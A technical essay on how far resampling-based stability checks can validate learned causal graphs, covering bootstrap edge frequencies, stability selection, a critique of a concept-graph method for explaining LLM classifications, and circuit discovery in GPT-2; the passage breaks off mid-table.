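| Records | Source of the edge frequencies | False edges | Missed edges (of 46) |
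|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Bootstrap | 3.4 | 25.1 |
| 1,000 | New datasets | 11.0 | 26.0 |
| 10,000 | Bootstrap | 4.9 | 20.3 |
| 10,000 | New datasets | 5.0 | 20.0 |

With 1,000 records, the bootstrap found about 21 of the 46 edges and added 3.4 false ones, so 86% of the edges it accepted were correct. With 10,000 records, it found about 26, but about the same proportion of accepted edges, 84%, were correct. An edge that joins the right two nodes but points the wrong way counts as both false and missed.

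The rows for new datasets are more troubling because they involve no resampling, yet the method still accepted at least four false edges at every threshold. The learning procedure repeated the same mistakes across datasets. Friedman and colleagues attributed these mistakes to the score or the search, and noted that a single missing edge can change the direction of several others. So even a perfect estimate of how often the procedure would return an edge is not the probability that the edge exists.

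### How much data two draws share

Resampling can make almost any graph look stable if the samples are similar enough. A bootstrap sample of N records omits any particular record with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37%. Each sample therefore contains about 63% of the original records, and two samples share about 0.63 × 0.63, or 40%, of them. Some analysts instead take random subsets without replacement. Two subsets that each contain 80% of the records share about 64% of them, so graphs learned from these subsets will tend to be more alike.

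The effect is easiest to quantify for a simple average. The last column below gives the average's standard deviation across draws, divided by its standard deviation across new datasets of the original size.

| Scheme | Originals in one draw | Originals in both of two draws | Relative spread of an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 63% | 40% | 1 |
| 50% subsets | 50% | 25% | 1 |
| 80% subsets | 80% | 64% | 0.5 |
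| 90% subsets | 90% | 81% | 0.33 |

Suppose an algorithm includes an edge when its estimated strength exceeds a fixed cut-off, and on the original data the estimate is one standard error above it. The edge will appear in about 84% of bootstrap samples, 98% of the 80% subsets and 99.9% of the 90% subsets. The edge and the evidence for it are the same in each case, so an edge frequency is hard to interpret without knowing the resampling scheme. An average computed on half-size subsets varies about as much as it would across new samples of the original size, but an algorithm given half the records will also miss more of the weak edges.

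### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, showed how to choose the threshold so as to limit the number of false edges. Their method takes many random subsets of half the records, runs the selection algorithm on each and keeps the edges that appear in at least a share π of the runs. If there are p possible edges and the algorithm selects q of them on average, then

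expected number of false edges kept ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p).

Ten nodes allow p = 45 undirected edges. If the algorithm selects six edges per run on average and the threshold π is 0.9, the bound on the expected number of false edges is 36 / (0.8 × 45) = 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises the bound to 4. When every run selects exactly six edges, at most six can reach a frequency of 0.9, so a guarantee of no more than one false edge on average is useful but not very strict.

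The bound comes from splitting the records into two halves. The halves share no records, so their results are independent. If a false edge appears in one half with probability at most q/p, it appears in both with probability at most (q/p)². An edge that appears in a share π of all the halves must appear in both halves of at least a share 2π − 1 of the splits. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a false edge does this is at most (q/p)² / (2π − 1). Summing over at most p false edges gives the bound. In the example, the probability is at most 2.2% for each false edge, and 45 × 2.2% is about 1.

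The step that limits the probability to q/p needs two assumptions. The algorithm must be no more likely to select false edges than random guessing, and the false edges must be *exchangeable*, which implies that all are equally likely to be selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann considered the first assumption harmless and the second stronger than one would wish. Exchangeability is often implausible in graphs. If a affects c only through b, and the measurements of b are imprecise, an algorithm is much more likely to add a false edge between a and c than between two unrelated variables.

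They tested the method on the expression levels of 160 genes, which allow 12,720 undirected edges, and set the bound at 30 false edges. When they shuffled each gene's values separately, so that the correct graph had no edges, stability selection kept very few or none. The standard algorithm without subsampling did much worse. However, shuffling makes all the genes unrelated, which is exactly the situation in which false edges are exchangeable.

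The subsets have to be half-size because the proof relies on two halves that don't overlap. According to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), larger subsets would require a different bound. *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard, 2014) extends the theory to subsets of any size.

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, refined the method by always using both halves of each split. The original bound then holds for any number of splits, even one. They also proved a bound that needs neither of the two assumptions, but it limits the expected number of kept edges that the algorithm would rarely select from a half-size dataset, rather than the expected number of false edges. In the ten-node example, on average at most 1 kept edge has a selection probability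 of 13% (6/45) or less. A false edge that the algorithm selects nearly every time does not count towards this limit, so without assumptions about the false edges, the guarantee concerns whether the kept edges are reproducible, not whether they exist.

### Extra edges from the bootstrap

The bootstrap also tends to produce graphs with too many edges. In *Bias-Corrected Bootstrap and Model Uncertainty*, Steck and Jaakkola (2003) traced this to dependences that resampling creates. A bootstrap sample contains the random error of the original data and adds about as much of its own, but the score treats it as a fresh sample of the same size. With 300 records of two unrelated yes/no variables, BIC adds a false edge in about 1.7% of datasets but in about 9% of bootstrap samples.

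Steck and Jaakkola calculated that bootstrapping inflates the log-likelihood by about half a unit per parameter, and proposed subtracting this amount from the score. They compared the number of edges in graphs learned from the original data, from ordinary bootstrap samples, from bootstrap samples with the corrected score, and from subsets with a random tenth of the records removed. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

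| Data | Original | Bootstrap | Corrected bootstrap | Tenth removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, 300 simulated records | 41 | 49.1 ± 11.5 | 40.7 ± 4.9 | 41.1 ± 0.9 |
| Yeast genes, 320 measurements | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 135.7 ± 51.1 | 57.8 ± 3.5 | 63.1 ± 2.3 |

On the yeast data, the ordinary bootstrap more than doubled the number of edges and gave high frequencies to many edges that were mostly absent from graphs learned from the original data. The last column shows the effect of overlap. On the alarm data, removing a tenth of the records barely changed the number of edges, and Steck and Jaakkola doubted whether that small variation is a good measure of the real uncertainty.

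These results seem to conflict with Friedman and colleagues' finding that high-frequency edges are rarely false. The test network may be part of the explanation. Steck and Jaakkola suspect that the alarm network has unusually strong relationships, which stand out even in small datasets. Gene data are much noisier. A high threshold also removes extra edges that differ from one resample to the next, but it cannot remove those that recur across resamples.

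Banerjee, Andrews and Kummerfeld (2025), in *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques*, compared the bootstrap with subsets of 50% and 90%. They simulated networks of 20 or 100 variables and datasets of 40 to 10,240 records, and resampled each dataset 100 times. They also tried a bootstrap whose score uses the *effective sample size*, about N/2, to account for repeated records. This is another way to make the score stricter, and it had much the same effect as doubling the BIC penalty.

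All the schemes protected against false edges when data were scarce. On sparse networks of 20 variables, each reached a precision above 0.8 with 100 records, whereas a single run on the full data needed about 1,000 records to do so. No scheme was always best, but the bootstrap without the adjustment often did badly.

Banerjee and colleagues also measured *calibration*, meaning whether edges with a frequency of, say, 80% are real 80% of the time. On sparse networks of 100 variables, the average gap between frequency and truth was below 0.02 for the 90% subsets, but could remain at 0.07 to 0.08 for the unadjusted bootstrap even with 10,240 records. The result for the 90% subsets is less impressive than it looks, because those networks have only about 100 edges among 4,950 possible pairs. If the measure covers every pair, giving them all a frequency of zero would also produce a gap of about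 0.02.

Overlap between the 90% subsets is still a problem, even though they were well calibrated. The simulated data satisfied the algorithms' assumptions, so with enough records a single run was already mostly right, and frequencies close to 0 or 1 were appropriate. When an algorithm is consistently wrong, overlap gives its errors frequencies close to 1 as well.

### Alternatives to edge frequencies

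Some recent work replaces the frequency of each edge with a set of graphs or orderings consistent with the data. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes a method that tests every possible causal order of the variables. For each order, it predicts every variable from the earlier ones and uses a bootstrap to test whether the remaining errors are compatible with the assumed model. The orders that pass form a *confidence set*, which contains the true order with a chosen probability if the model is right and the dataset is large.

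A confidence set preserves information that an average would lose. Suppose the data cannot determine whether *a* affects *b* or *b* affects *a*. The confidence set for the effect of *a* on *b* may then contain zero (if *b* affects *a*) and every value from 0.3 to 0.5 (if *a* affects *b*). An average over the two directions might be 0.2, which is outside the set.

The distinction matters to anyone using the graph to estimate an effect size. A common approach is to learn a graph, adjust for the parents of the cause and report a confidence interval. That interval treats the learned graph as known, so it omits the uncertainty about its edges (*How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, 2026). *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) prefers Bayesian sampling of graphs to the bootstrap because it gives the probability that a particular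 set of variables is a valid adjustment set and takes less computation.

Applied work still commonly uses edge frequencies. In *Causal Discovery of Radiation Response Mechanisms in Human Cells* (2026), the researchers learned gene graphs from ten bootstrap samples and kept the edges that appeared in at least half of them. With so few samples, an edge that would return in only 80% of a long series of resamples still has about an 11% chance of appearing in all ten. The researchers treat the edges found in every run as a starting point for hypotheses that still require experiments, which seems right.

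### Stable but wrong edges

Resampling only reveals errors that vary from sample to sample. Suppose a target model scores loan applicants on income and existing debt. An analyst has the postcodes, debts and scores of 1,000 applicants, but not their incomes. Richer people live in richer areas, so the average wealth of a postcode correlates at 0.5 with the score, entirely because of income.

That correlation is more than 20 standard errors from zero, and none of the recorded variables accounts for it. The learning algorithm will therefore connect postcode and score in almost every resample, and adding more applicants would make the edge even more stable. But the model doesn't use postcodes, so changing only an applicant's postcode would not change the score.

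An edge like this can pass all the tests so far. Its bootstrap frequency is close to 100%, and the correction for extra edges makes no difference because the correlation is real. Stability selection keeps it too. The theorem that assumes exchangeability doesn't apply, since this false edge is far more likely to be selected than one between unrelated variables. Shah and Samworth's version doesn't count it as an error.

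Finding the mistake in a gene network may take a laboratory experiment, but with a target model it can take little effort, because the analyst can change the postcode and query the model again. This is a good reason to test an explanatory graph by intervention even when its edges are very stable.

### Checking graphs against each other

When interventions are impossible, another check is to learn graphs from different subsets of the variables, using all the records each time. Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) propose this in *Self-Compatibility*, and call the graphs *compatible* if a single causal model could have produced all the graphs.

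The loan example shows how this can expose an unrecorded common cause. Assume that the analyst also knows where each applicant works, and that place of work affects postcode but has nothing to do with income or debt. Debt affects the score but is unrelated to postcode. The PC algorithm, with no information about which variable came first, would give these results:

- From place of work, postcode and score, it finds that place of work and score are each related to postcode but not to each other. This is the pattern of two faults and one alarm, so it draws both arrows into postcode, including score → postcode.
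- From debt, postcode and score, it finds that debt and postcode are each related to the score but not to each other. It draws both arrows into the score, including postcode → score.

The two graphs give the same edge opposite directions, so at least one is wrong, and in this case both are. More data would not remove the contradiction, and resampling the records for either graph would not reveal it. Faller and colleagues construct a similar contradiction without an unrecorded cause, using a coincidence that makes two related variables look independent.

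If an algorithm's assumptions hold for every subset of the variables, the graphs it learns from those subsets will provably be compatible once there is enough data. A contradiction therefore means that an assumption is false or the sample is too small. It doesn't show which edge is wrong, and the graph learned from all the variables could still be correct. Removing variables can also cause a contradiction, because a subset may leave out a common cause that the full dataset includes. The check is therefore fairer to algorithms that allow for unrecorded causes, such as FCI, than to PC.

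In experiments by Faller and colleagues, an incompatibility score correlated significantly with the structural Hamming distance to the true graph, so it may help in choosing between algorithms when the true graph is unknown. But compatibility is only a necessary condition. They describe an algorithm that orders the variables by a simple statistic, draws an arrow from each one to every later one, and allows for an unrecorded common cause behind every pair. Its graphs never contradict each other because they imply no definite prediction about any intervention.

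A wrong edge can also survive because the variables that would expose it are missing. If the loan records contained neither place of work nor debt, every subset that included postcode and score would connect them in the same way, and the check would find no contradiction.

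## A causal graph of the concepts behind a language model's classifications

In the loan example, the analyst had a table with a column for each variable. A language model reads free text, which has no columns, so an explanatory graph of its decisions needs nodes before an algorithm can learn the edges. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, get the nodes from the model. They have it classify a collection of texts, name concepts that distinguish the classes, and annotate every text for each concept. An algorithm then learns a graph that leads from the text, through the concepts, to the predicted class.

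They explained three models (Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B) on three tasks:

- Diagnosis: 1,448 synthetic patient descriptions, which the model classifies as migraine, sinusitis or influenza.
- Sentiment: 2,096 film reviews from the website IMDB, which it classifies as positive or negative.
- Judging: 395 examples built from Reddit, in each of which it chooses the better of two answers to a question. What makes an answer good depends on the question, so this task has a separate graph for every question analysed (48 for Gemini, 18 for Qwen and 10 for GPT-OSS).

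Nobody knows the correct graph for any of these tasks. The authors therefore rely on predictive fidelity and structural stability.

### One text through the pipeline

The paper illustrates the method with an invented task, deciding from a short description whether a papaya is tasty. The target model labels the description "Today I ate a bright orange, mushy papaya" as "not tasty". The method then uses this label, even if the dataset's label is "tasty", because the graph is supposed to explain the model's classifications.

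Next, the model receives small batches of labelled texts and proposes concepts that separate the classes, in this case softness, colour and origin. Then, for each concept, it annotates every text with the classes that the description supports. With two classes, there are four possible values: neither (the concept is absent), "tasty", "not tasty" or both. For example, "mushy" makes softness support "not tasty", and "bright orange" makes colour support "tasty".

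Every ten batches, the method removes concepts that seldom favour some classes over others. To be kept in a two-class task, a concept has to favour one class over the other in more than half of the texts. Most of the descriptions don't mention where the papaya came from, so the method removes origin. In the real tasks, four or five concepts remain. For diagnosis, for example, GPT-OSS produced fever, fatigue, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity.

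The original texts cover only a few of the possible combinations of concept values. With three diseases, each concept has eight possible values, so five concepts allow 8⁵, or 32,768, combinations, but there are only 1,448 patient descriptions. The model therefore writes *counterfactual* texts, which are versions of a text with one concept changed. For each concept in turn, the method picks a class at random. If the concept doesn't already support that class, the model must rewrite the text so that it does. Otherwise, the model must remove that support. Suppose the method picks "tasty" for softness, which doesn't yet support "tasty". The model changes the softness but not the colour, writing "Today I ate a bright orange, firm papaya", and then annotates the result.

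The method keeps a new text only if the intended concept changed as requested and no more than one or two others changed. Here softness now supports "tasty" and colour hasn't changed, so the method adds the text to the dataset and starts the next edit from it. When a text fails, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. The chain goes through all the concepts 11 times, so one original text can produce up to 22 new ones in the papaya task and 55 in a task with five concepts.

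The authors call this procedure "MCMC-inspired". Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) explores a large space in small random steps, with an acceptance rule that makes the samples follow a chosen distribution in the long run. The pass-or-fail rule here gives no such guarantee, so the final mixture of texts depends partly on which edits the model manages to make.

### Learning the edges

The last step runs the σ-CG algorithm on the annotations and predicted classes. Forré and Mooij (2018) developed this algorithm in *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models with Cycles* for systems with feedback loops and unrecorded common causes. Like the PC algorithm, it starts by testing which variables are independent, but it looks for the graph that conflicts least with the test results overall. Each result has the weight ln p − ln α, where p is the test's p-value and α is a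 significance level such as 0.01. A p-value of 0.5 has a weight of 3.9 in favour of independence, and a p-value of one in a million has a weight of 9.2 against it. A graph's penalty is the sum of the absolute weights of the results it contradicts. Several graphs can tie for the lowest penalty.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues chose σ-CG because they could not rule out loops among a model's concepts, and because it can handle discrete variables. They also decided in advance that no arrow could enter the text or leave the prediction, and that the text could influence the prediction only through the concepts.

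These constraints can hide mistakes. For example, the model might recognise influenza from the overall impression of a description and then, when asked about fatigue, annotate it as supporting influenza because of that diagnosis. In that case the diagnosis influences the annotation, but the graph can only show an arrow from fatigue to the diagnosis.

The graph also can't represent influences other than the concepts. In the judging task, one such influence is the order of the two answers. Swapping them changed the model's choice in more than 30% of cases. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues presented every pair in both orders, which is a reasonable way to balance the data but leaves the effect of order out of the graphs.

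The data expansion creates two further problems, which the paper doesn't discuss. Forré and Mooij assume no selection bias, but the expansion selects texts by their annotations. If making a patient's fever worse also changes fatigue, congestion and light sensitivity, the method discards the new text. The remaining texts will tend to understate how much the concepts change together.

The other problem is that ordinary independence tests treat every text as a separate observation, but the texts in a chain are edited copies of one another. If 100 original texts yield 5,500 counterfactuals, a correlation of 0.1 between two concepts is 7.4 standard errors from zero when each text counts separately. If each chain contained no more information than a single text, the same correlation would be one standard error from zero. The correct figure is somewhere in between, because the texts drift from the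 original as edits accumulate. Tests that ignore the chains will still overstate the evidence for a correlation and are likely to add edges to the graph.

Each counterfactual text in the expansion is an attempt to change one particular concept, but the pipeline, as described, does not use this information. It combines all the texts into a single dataset before learning the graph, although σ-CG can accept a record of which variable an experimenter changed in each case. Rewriting a text is an imperfect intervention because other concepts may change too, but knowing the target concept could still help determine the direction of an edge.

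### Predicting each node from its parents

The fidelity test is based on the idea that a node's parents should contain all the information the other concepts provide about it. For each node, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues trained a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) to predict the node's value from its parents. They then did the same with every set of concepts that did not include all the parents. They repeated this ten times, each time using a random 80% of the expanded data to learn the graph and fit the regressions, and the other 20% to measure accuracy.

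The table gives the accuracy of the parents, the average accuracy of the alternative sets, and how often the parents ranked among the best three. The first set of columns is for predicting the class and the second for predicting the concepts.

| Model | Task | Class: parents | Class: others | Class: top three | Concepts: parents | Concepts: others | Concepts: top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
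| Gemini-2-Flash | Diagnosis | 0.67 | 0.61 | 100% | 0.54 | 0.51 | 96.7% |
| Gemini-2-Flash | Sentiment | 0.80 | 0.77 | 80% | 0.61 | 0.58 | 95.0% |
| Gemini-2-Flash | Judging | 0.79 | 0.74 | 57.5% | 0.83 | 0.72 | 80.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Diagnosis | 0.67 | 0.59 | 100% | 0.53 | 0.48 | 76.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Sentiment | 0.84 | 0.78 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 78.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Judging | 0.83 | 0.78 | 53.0% | 0.77 | 0.67 | 86.2% |
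| Qwen3-14B | Diagnosis | 0.63 | 0.56 | 50% | 0.65 | 0.54 | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Sentiment | 0.80 | 0.75 | 80% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Judging | 0.64 | 0.62 | 64.4% | 0.88 | 0.80 | 82.9% |

The parents beat the average alternative in all 18 comparisons. They would rank in the top three by chance about 12% of the time for the class and 27% for the concepts. The weakest result, 50% for Qwen's diagnoses, is well above both rates.

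An appendix to the paper makes the stronger claim that alternative sets of concepts sometimes equalled the parents but never outperformed them. The parents would then always rank first or tie for first. Yet the top-three rate is 100% in only three of the 18 comparisons, and for Qwen's diagnoses the parents missed the top three in half of the splits. The claim is compatible with the table only if, whenever the parents missed the top three, at least three alternatives tied exactly with them and were ranked ahead. Such ties are conceivable in the judging task, where each graph has its own small dataset, but hard to believe for diagnosis.

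The parents' accuracy in predicting the class is also the graph's predictive fidelity in the usual sense, and it is modest. On diagnosis, the parents in the Gemini graph predict Gemini's answer for held-out texts with an accuracy of 0.67. The paper compares this with the 0.33 expected from random guessing, but a surrogate that always gave the most common answer could score higher than 0.33. The diagnosis prompt instructs the model to answer "influenza" when no condition is dominant, and changing symptoms one at a time may well produce many mixed descriptions. If half the answers were "influenza", a surrogate that always gave that answer would score 0.50.

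The annotations also make the task easier than it looks. An annotation such as "the fever in this description supports influenza" is already a partial diagnosis, whereas "the patient has a fever" is only a fact about the patient. A regression from annotations to diagnosis therefore partly measures whether the model answers consistently when a similar question is asked in two forms. A fairer test of whether concepts explain the answer would use annotations that record only whether a symptom is present and how severe it is.

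### When the parents should predict best

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues apply the same test to every node, but its logic holds only for the predicted class. This argument is not in the paper but follows from how causal graphs work. Once a node's parents are known, its more distant ancestors add no information about it, but its children still can. The predicted class has no children because the method forbids arrows out of it. Its true parents should therefore predict it at least as well as any other set of concepts, provided that there is enough data, the annotations are accurate, nothing unrecorded interferes and the regression can represent the relationship. A concept can have children, and a set that includes them may predict it better than its true parents do.

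In an example chain A → B → C of yes/no concepts, A is "yes" in half of the texts, B has the same value as A in 60% of them, and C has the same value as B in 95%. Predicting B is 60% accurate from its parent, A, and 95% accurate from its child, C. The set containing only C counts as an alternative because it lacks B's parent, so the correct graph scores 35 points lower than an alternative.

The reversed chain C → B → A is an equivalent graph, but it scores much better on the test because C is then the parent of B, and parents score 95%. For concepts, a high score may only mean that the algorithm pointed the arrows from stronger predictors to weaker ones. The test is valid only for the class, where Qwen's diagnosis graph has a top-three rate of 50%, compared with 92.5% for concepts.

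That 50% doesn't prove that Qwen's graph is wrong, because the conditions for the final node may not hold either. For example, if the model annotates fever unreliably, fatigue can help predict the diagnosis even when the diagnosis doesn't depend on fatigue. The symptoms in these texts are bound to be related, because Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, generated the texts by choosing a disease and then giving the patient symptoms to match.

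The test can also miss a parent of the final node. Suppose a model answers "migraine" whenever a description mentions light sensitivity but not fever. Half of the descriptions mention light sensitivity and, independently, a fifth mention fever. Light sensitivity alone predicts whether the answer is "migraine" with 90% accuracy, fever alone with 60%, and the two together with 100%. A graph that shows light sensitivity as the only parent still ranks first, because the rules exclude the pair from the comparison for containing all the parents shown in the graph.

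A graph can beat the average alternative even more easily, because many of the alternatives contain fewer concepts than the parent set. Suppose all five concepts are equally useful and adding any one to the regression raises accuracy by three points. A graph that lists three of them at random as parents has 27 competitors (leaving out the empty set), with an average of 2.4 concepts each, so it beats their average accuracy by about two points. With four random parents, the advantage is nearly five points. The actual differences for the class are between two and eight points, so size alone could explain some of them.

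A better test would compare the parents with other sets of the same size. The top-three rate is more informative than the average, but the 12% chance level has a similar weakness, because it is calculated as if all sets were equally likely to do well. A graph with many arrows into the class would easily exceed 12%.

### Training and test texts from the same chain

Held-out texts are a good test of fidelity only if they aren't close variants of the training texts. The paper makes random 80/20 splits of the expanded data and mentions no attempt to keep texts from the same original together. If the split ignores chains, a text in the middle of a chain has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of its two neighbors in the training data. For example, the firm papaya may be in the test set while the mushy one is in the training set.

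In the judging task, each graph starts from one question with one pair of answers, so all of its training and test texts come from that one example.

The regressions have only a few inputs and can't memorise texts, so the overlap probably adds less to their accuracy than it would for a large neural network. Its effect on the graph is clearer. Each chain contains accidental associations, such as a patient's fever and congestion happening to change together, and the algorithm may turn these into edges. The same associations recur in the test data and make the edges look real. Assigning each whole chain to either the training or the test data would prevent this for diagnosis and sentiment.

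A second experiment in the paper comes closer to doing that. For these two tasks, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues set some original texts aside and expanded them separately to make a new test set. They then compared training on all the original training texts, only those that had started successful chains, and those plus their counterfactuals. On average, the third option gave the highest accuracy for all three models, and the parents again did better than the average set of concepts. The clearest exceptions were some symptoms in Gemini's diagnosis graph, which became harder to predict when counterfactuals were added.

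This makes it unlikely that the parents' advantage comes entirely from shared chains. It is weaker evidence that the counterfactuals are useful, because the new test texts come from the same rewriting procedure as the counterfactual training texts, which naturally favors training on rewritten texts. A test on unedited patient descriptions would show whether that advantage carries over to the inputs people care about. The paper argues against such a test because the original texts cover too few combinations of concepts. That is a good reason to report both results, since a graph that is accurate only for rare combinations will not help much with ordinary patients.

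### A consensus graph that stops changing

To test stability, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues built graphs at successive stages of the data expansion for the diagnosis and sentiment tasks. At each stage they learned ten graphs, each from a random 80% of the texts generated so far, and combined them into a *consensus graph* containing every edge that appeared in at least five of the ten. The structural Hamming distance between consensus graphs from different stages measured how much the structure was still changing.

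The distance between successive consensus graphs eventually reached zero for Gemini and Qwen, but for GPT-OSS it fell and then levelled off slightly above zero. The paper's main text states that the distance drops to zero, but the GPT-OSS exception appears only in the appendix.

A distance of zero shows that the consensus graph has converged, so more data of the same kind no longer changes it. It does not show that individual runs agree, because voting removes most of the variation between them. Suppose the procedure finds ten edges, each with an independent 80% chance of appearing in any one run. Two single graphs will then differ on 3.2 of these edges on average. But if an edge needs five votes out of ten to enter the consensus graph, each will get in 99.4% of the time, and two consensus graphs will be identical in about 88% of cases.

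The runs aren't independent either. Two 80% subsets share much of their data, and even the texts they don't share may come from the same chain. Successive stages overlap too, since each one includes all the texts from the stages before it. If every stage adds the same number of texts, 90% of the texts at the tenth stage were already there at the ninth.

The paper allows for a similar problem in another of its measures. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, to track how much each addition of texts changed the distribution of concept combinations. This divergence shrinks as the dataset grows, even if the new texts are nothing like the old ones. The paper therefore compares the observed values with two extremes, one in which all the new texts have unseen combinations and another in which they repeat existing ones. Over time the observed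 values moved from the first extreme towards the second. The distance between consensus graphs needs a comparable adjustment, because adding a small amount of data to a large amount will rarely change many edges.

A simple improvement would be to report how often each edge appeared in the ten graphs, because the consensus graph doesn't distinguish an edge found in five of them from an edge found in all ten. Reporting the distance between pairs of individual graphs would also help, especially if the subsets contained whole chains.

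### Concepts chosen once

All of these comparisons use the same nodes. The authors extracted the concepts once for each model and task, and they acknowledge that grouping the texts into different batches might have produced other concepts. This matters most for sentiment, where Gemini's concepts for film reviews were enjoyment, fulfilment, execution, sincerity and focus, while Qwen's were enjoyment, audience appeal, expectation management, emotional impact and performance quality. Only enjoyment appears in both lists, giving a Jaccard index of 1/9.

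Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues interpret such differences as a sign that the models reason differently. That may be true, but two extractions from the same model might differ just as much. Without a comparison of repeated extractions from one model, the differences could come from the models, the batches or the randomness in the extraction, which they ran at a temperature of 0.5 (a setting that makes output vary between runs). The diagnosis task is more reassuring, because all three models identified fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity. But these symptoms were deliberately written into the synthetic texts, so they were easy to find.

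Repeating the whole pipeline would measure this variation. The paper cites inference costs as the reason for extracting the concepts only once. It estimates, however, that the full extraction and expansion cost about $540 for Gemini, and that generating the counterfactuals for the two open-weight models used less than $5 of computing time. Several complete runs for Qwen and GPT-OSS therefore seem affordable. Comparing the resulting graphs would require deciding which concepts match, for example whether Qwen's "audience appeal" is the same as GPT-OSS's "audience engagement".

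Another limitation, which the authors also acknowledge, is that the same model classifies the texts, proposes the concepts, annotates them, writes the counterfactuals and decides whether each edit succeeded. If it misinterprets a concept, it can make the same mistake at every step, and the acceptance test won't detect it. For example, it may treat "firm" as evidence of a tasty papaya when most people would take it to mean unripe. This is not necessarily an error in an explanation of the model's own classifications, but it becomes one if the model interprets "firm" differently when it classifies than when it annotates.

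There is independent evidence that counterfactuals written by language models can mislead. When Toker and colleagues used them to estimate how symptoms affect a model's diagnosis, the estimates were much less faithful than those from matching each text with a similar one. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues suggest having human reviewers or several models check the annotations and counterfactuals.

Predicting each node from its parents tests one step of the graph at a time, so it doesn't verify longer chains, such as a path from fatigue through fever to the diagnosis. It doesn't verify single steps between concepts well either, because a node's children can affect the test.

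### Testing one edge at a time

A stronger test would check what the edges imply about interventions. Researchers working on explanations of time-series forecasts have proposed such a test for missing edges. If the graph has no edge from an input to the output, changing that input while holding the others fixed should leave the output unchanged.

If a model forecasts tomorrow's temperature from today's alone, yesterday's temperature is correlated with the forecast but has no influence on it, like the postcode in the loan example. Many attribution methods would still attribute part of the forecast to yesterday's temperature. A graph with an edge from yesterday's temperature to the forecast is wrong, and one without that edge passes the test. The test can check each edge separately, so it doesn't require knowing the complete correct graph.

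The same test works for language models. Suppose a diagnosis graph has no edge from fatigue to the predicted disease. An analyst could take 200 patient descriptions, rewrite each so that only the fatigue changes, and compare the model's answers before and after. Some answers may change only because the wording changed, so the analyst also needs control rewrites that change no symptom. If the answer changes in 3% of the control rewrites and 12% of the fatigue rewrites, the difference is about 3.5 standard errors, and the graph is missing an edge.

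The expansion already generates suitable pairs, since each accepted text is an edited version of an earlier one. The acceptance rule allows concepts other than the edited one to change, so the analyst would have to discard pairs where this happened. Otherwise, a new diagnosis after an edit to fatigue might be due to a change in fever. People or a different model should also check the edits, because the target model's own annotations might not record a change that affects its diagnosis.

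If the graph does contain an edge from fatigue to the diagnosis, changing fatigue alone should alter the diagnosis in at least some descriptions, and more often than in the control. This prediction is harder to refute, because fatigue might matter only in combinations that the 200 descriptions don't include. An unrealistic edit can also make an edge appear that doesn't matter in practice. A model might respond to a patient who is bedridden with exhaustion and also running a marathon, but that is little evidence of how it diagnoses real patients.

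Testing edges between concepts requires different data. To test whether fever influences the model's annotation of fatigue, the analyst has to change the fever and check whether the fatigue annotation changes too. The accepted counterfactuals don't work for this, because the model generates them under instructions to keep the other concepts fixed, and the acceptance rule rejects texts in which too many of those concepts change. The analyst would need to change the words about fever, leave the words about fatigue unchanged, and keep every edited text regardless of its annotations.

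## Circuits in GPT-2 and Llama under resampling

Some explanatory graphs use the model's components as nodes, unlike a concept graph, whose nodes come from the model's own description of its texts. A language model such as GPT-2 has a series of layers, each with several *attention heads*, which move information between words, and an *MLP*, a small network that processes each word position separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components read, so an edge runs from every component to those after it. The graph for GPT-2 small, the smallest version, has 32,491 edges.

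A *circuit* is a subgraph of these components and edges that researchers claim produces one behaviour. They usually look for circuits on narrow tasks with a clear right answer:

- Indirect object identification (IOI): after "When Ann and Tom left the shop, Tom handed a bag to", the model should continue with "Ann".
- Greater-Than: after "The siege lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", it should continue with a number above 41.
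- Subject–verb agreement (SVA): after "The keys", it should choose a plural verb.

To run a circuit alone as a surrogate, analysts must first decide what values the edges outside it should carry. They can set those edges to zero or give them the values they take on a *corrupted input*, a similar text that calls for a different answer. In the Greater-Than example, the corrupted text might say the siege began in 1701, so that information about the year 1741 can reach the output only through the circuit.

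### Scoring the edges

To find a circuit, an analyst gives each edge an importance score, which is the change in the output when that edge alone carries its value from the corrupted input:

S(e) = Y(with edge e corrupted) − Y(unchanged).

Y is usually the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. If Y falls from 3.0 to 2.2, the edge's score is −0.8. Because the score comes from an intervention, an edge that is only correlated with the answer, like the postcode in the loan example, scores zero.

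Computing exact scores for GPT-2 small on 100 texts takes about 6.5 million runs, at two runs per edge per text. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all the scores from two ordinary runs and one backward pass per text. It multiplies the change in an edge's value by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that value. The estimate is good only if the output changes roughly linearly. If the output is a² and a goes from 1 to 3, the true change is 8, but the gradient at the start is 2, so EAP gives 2 × 2 = 4. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, which gives the right answer in this example.

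The analyst then averages each edge's scores over all the texts, keeps the edges with the largest averages (ignoring the sign) and removes any that no longer connect to the rest. This cut-off can turn small changes in the scores into different edges. Suppose the circuit keeps three edges:

| Edge | Average score, dataset 1 | Average score, dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| b | 0.60 | 0.58 |
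| c | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| d | 0.40 | 0.41 |

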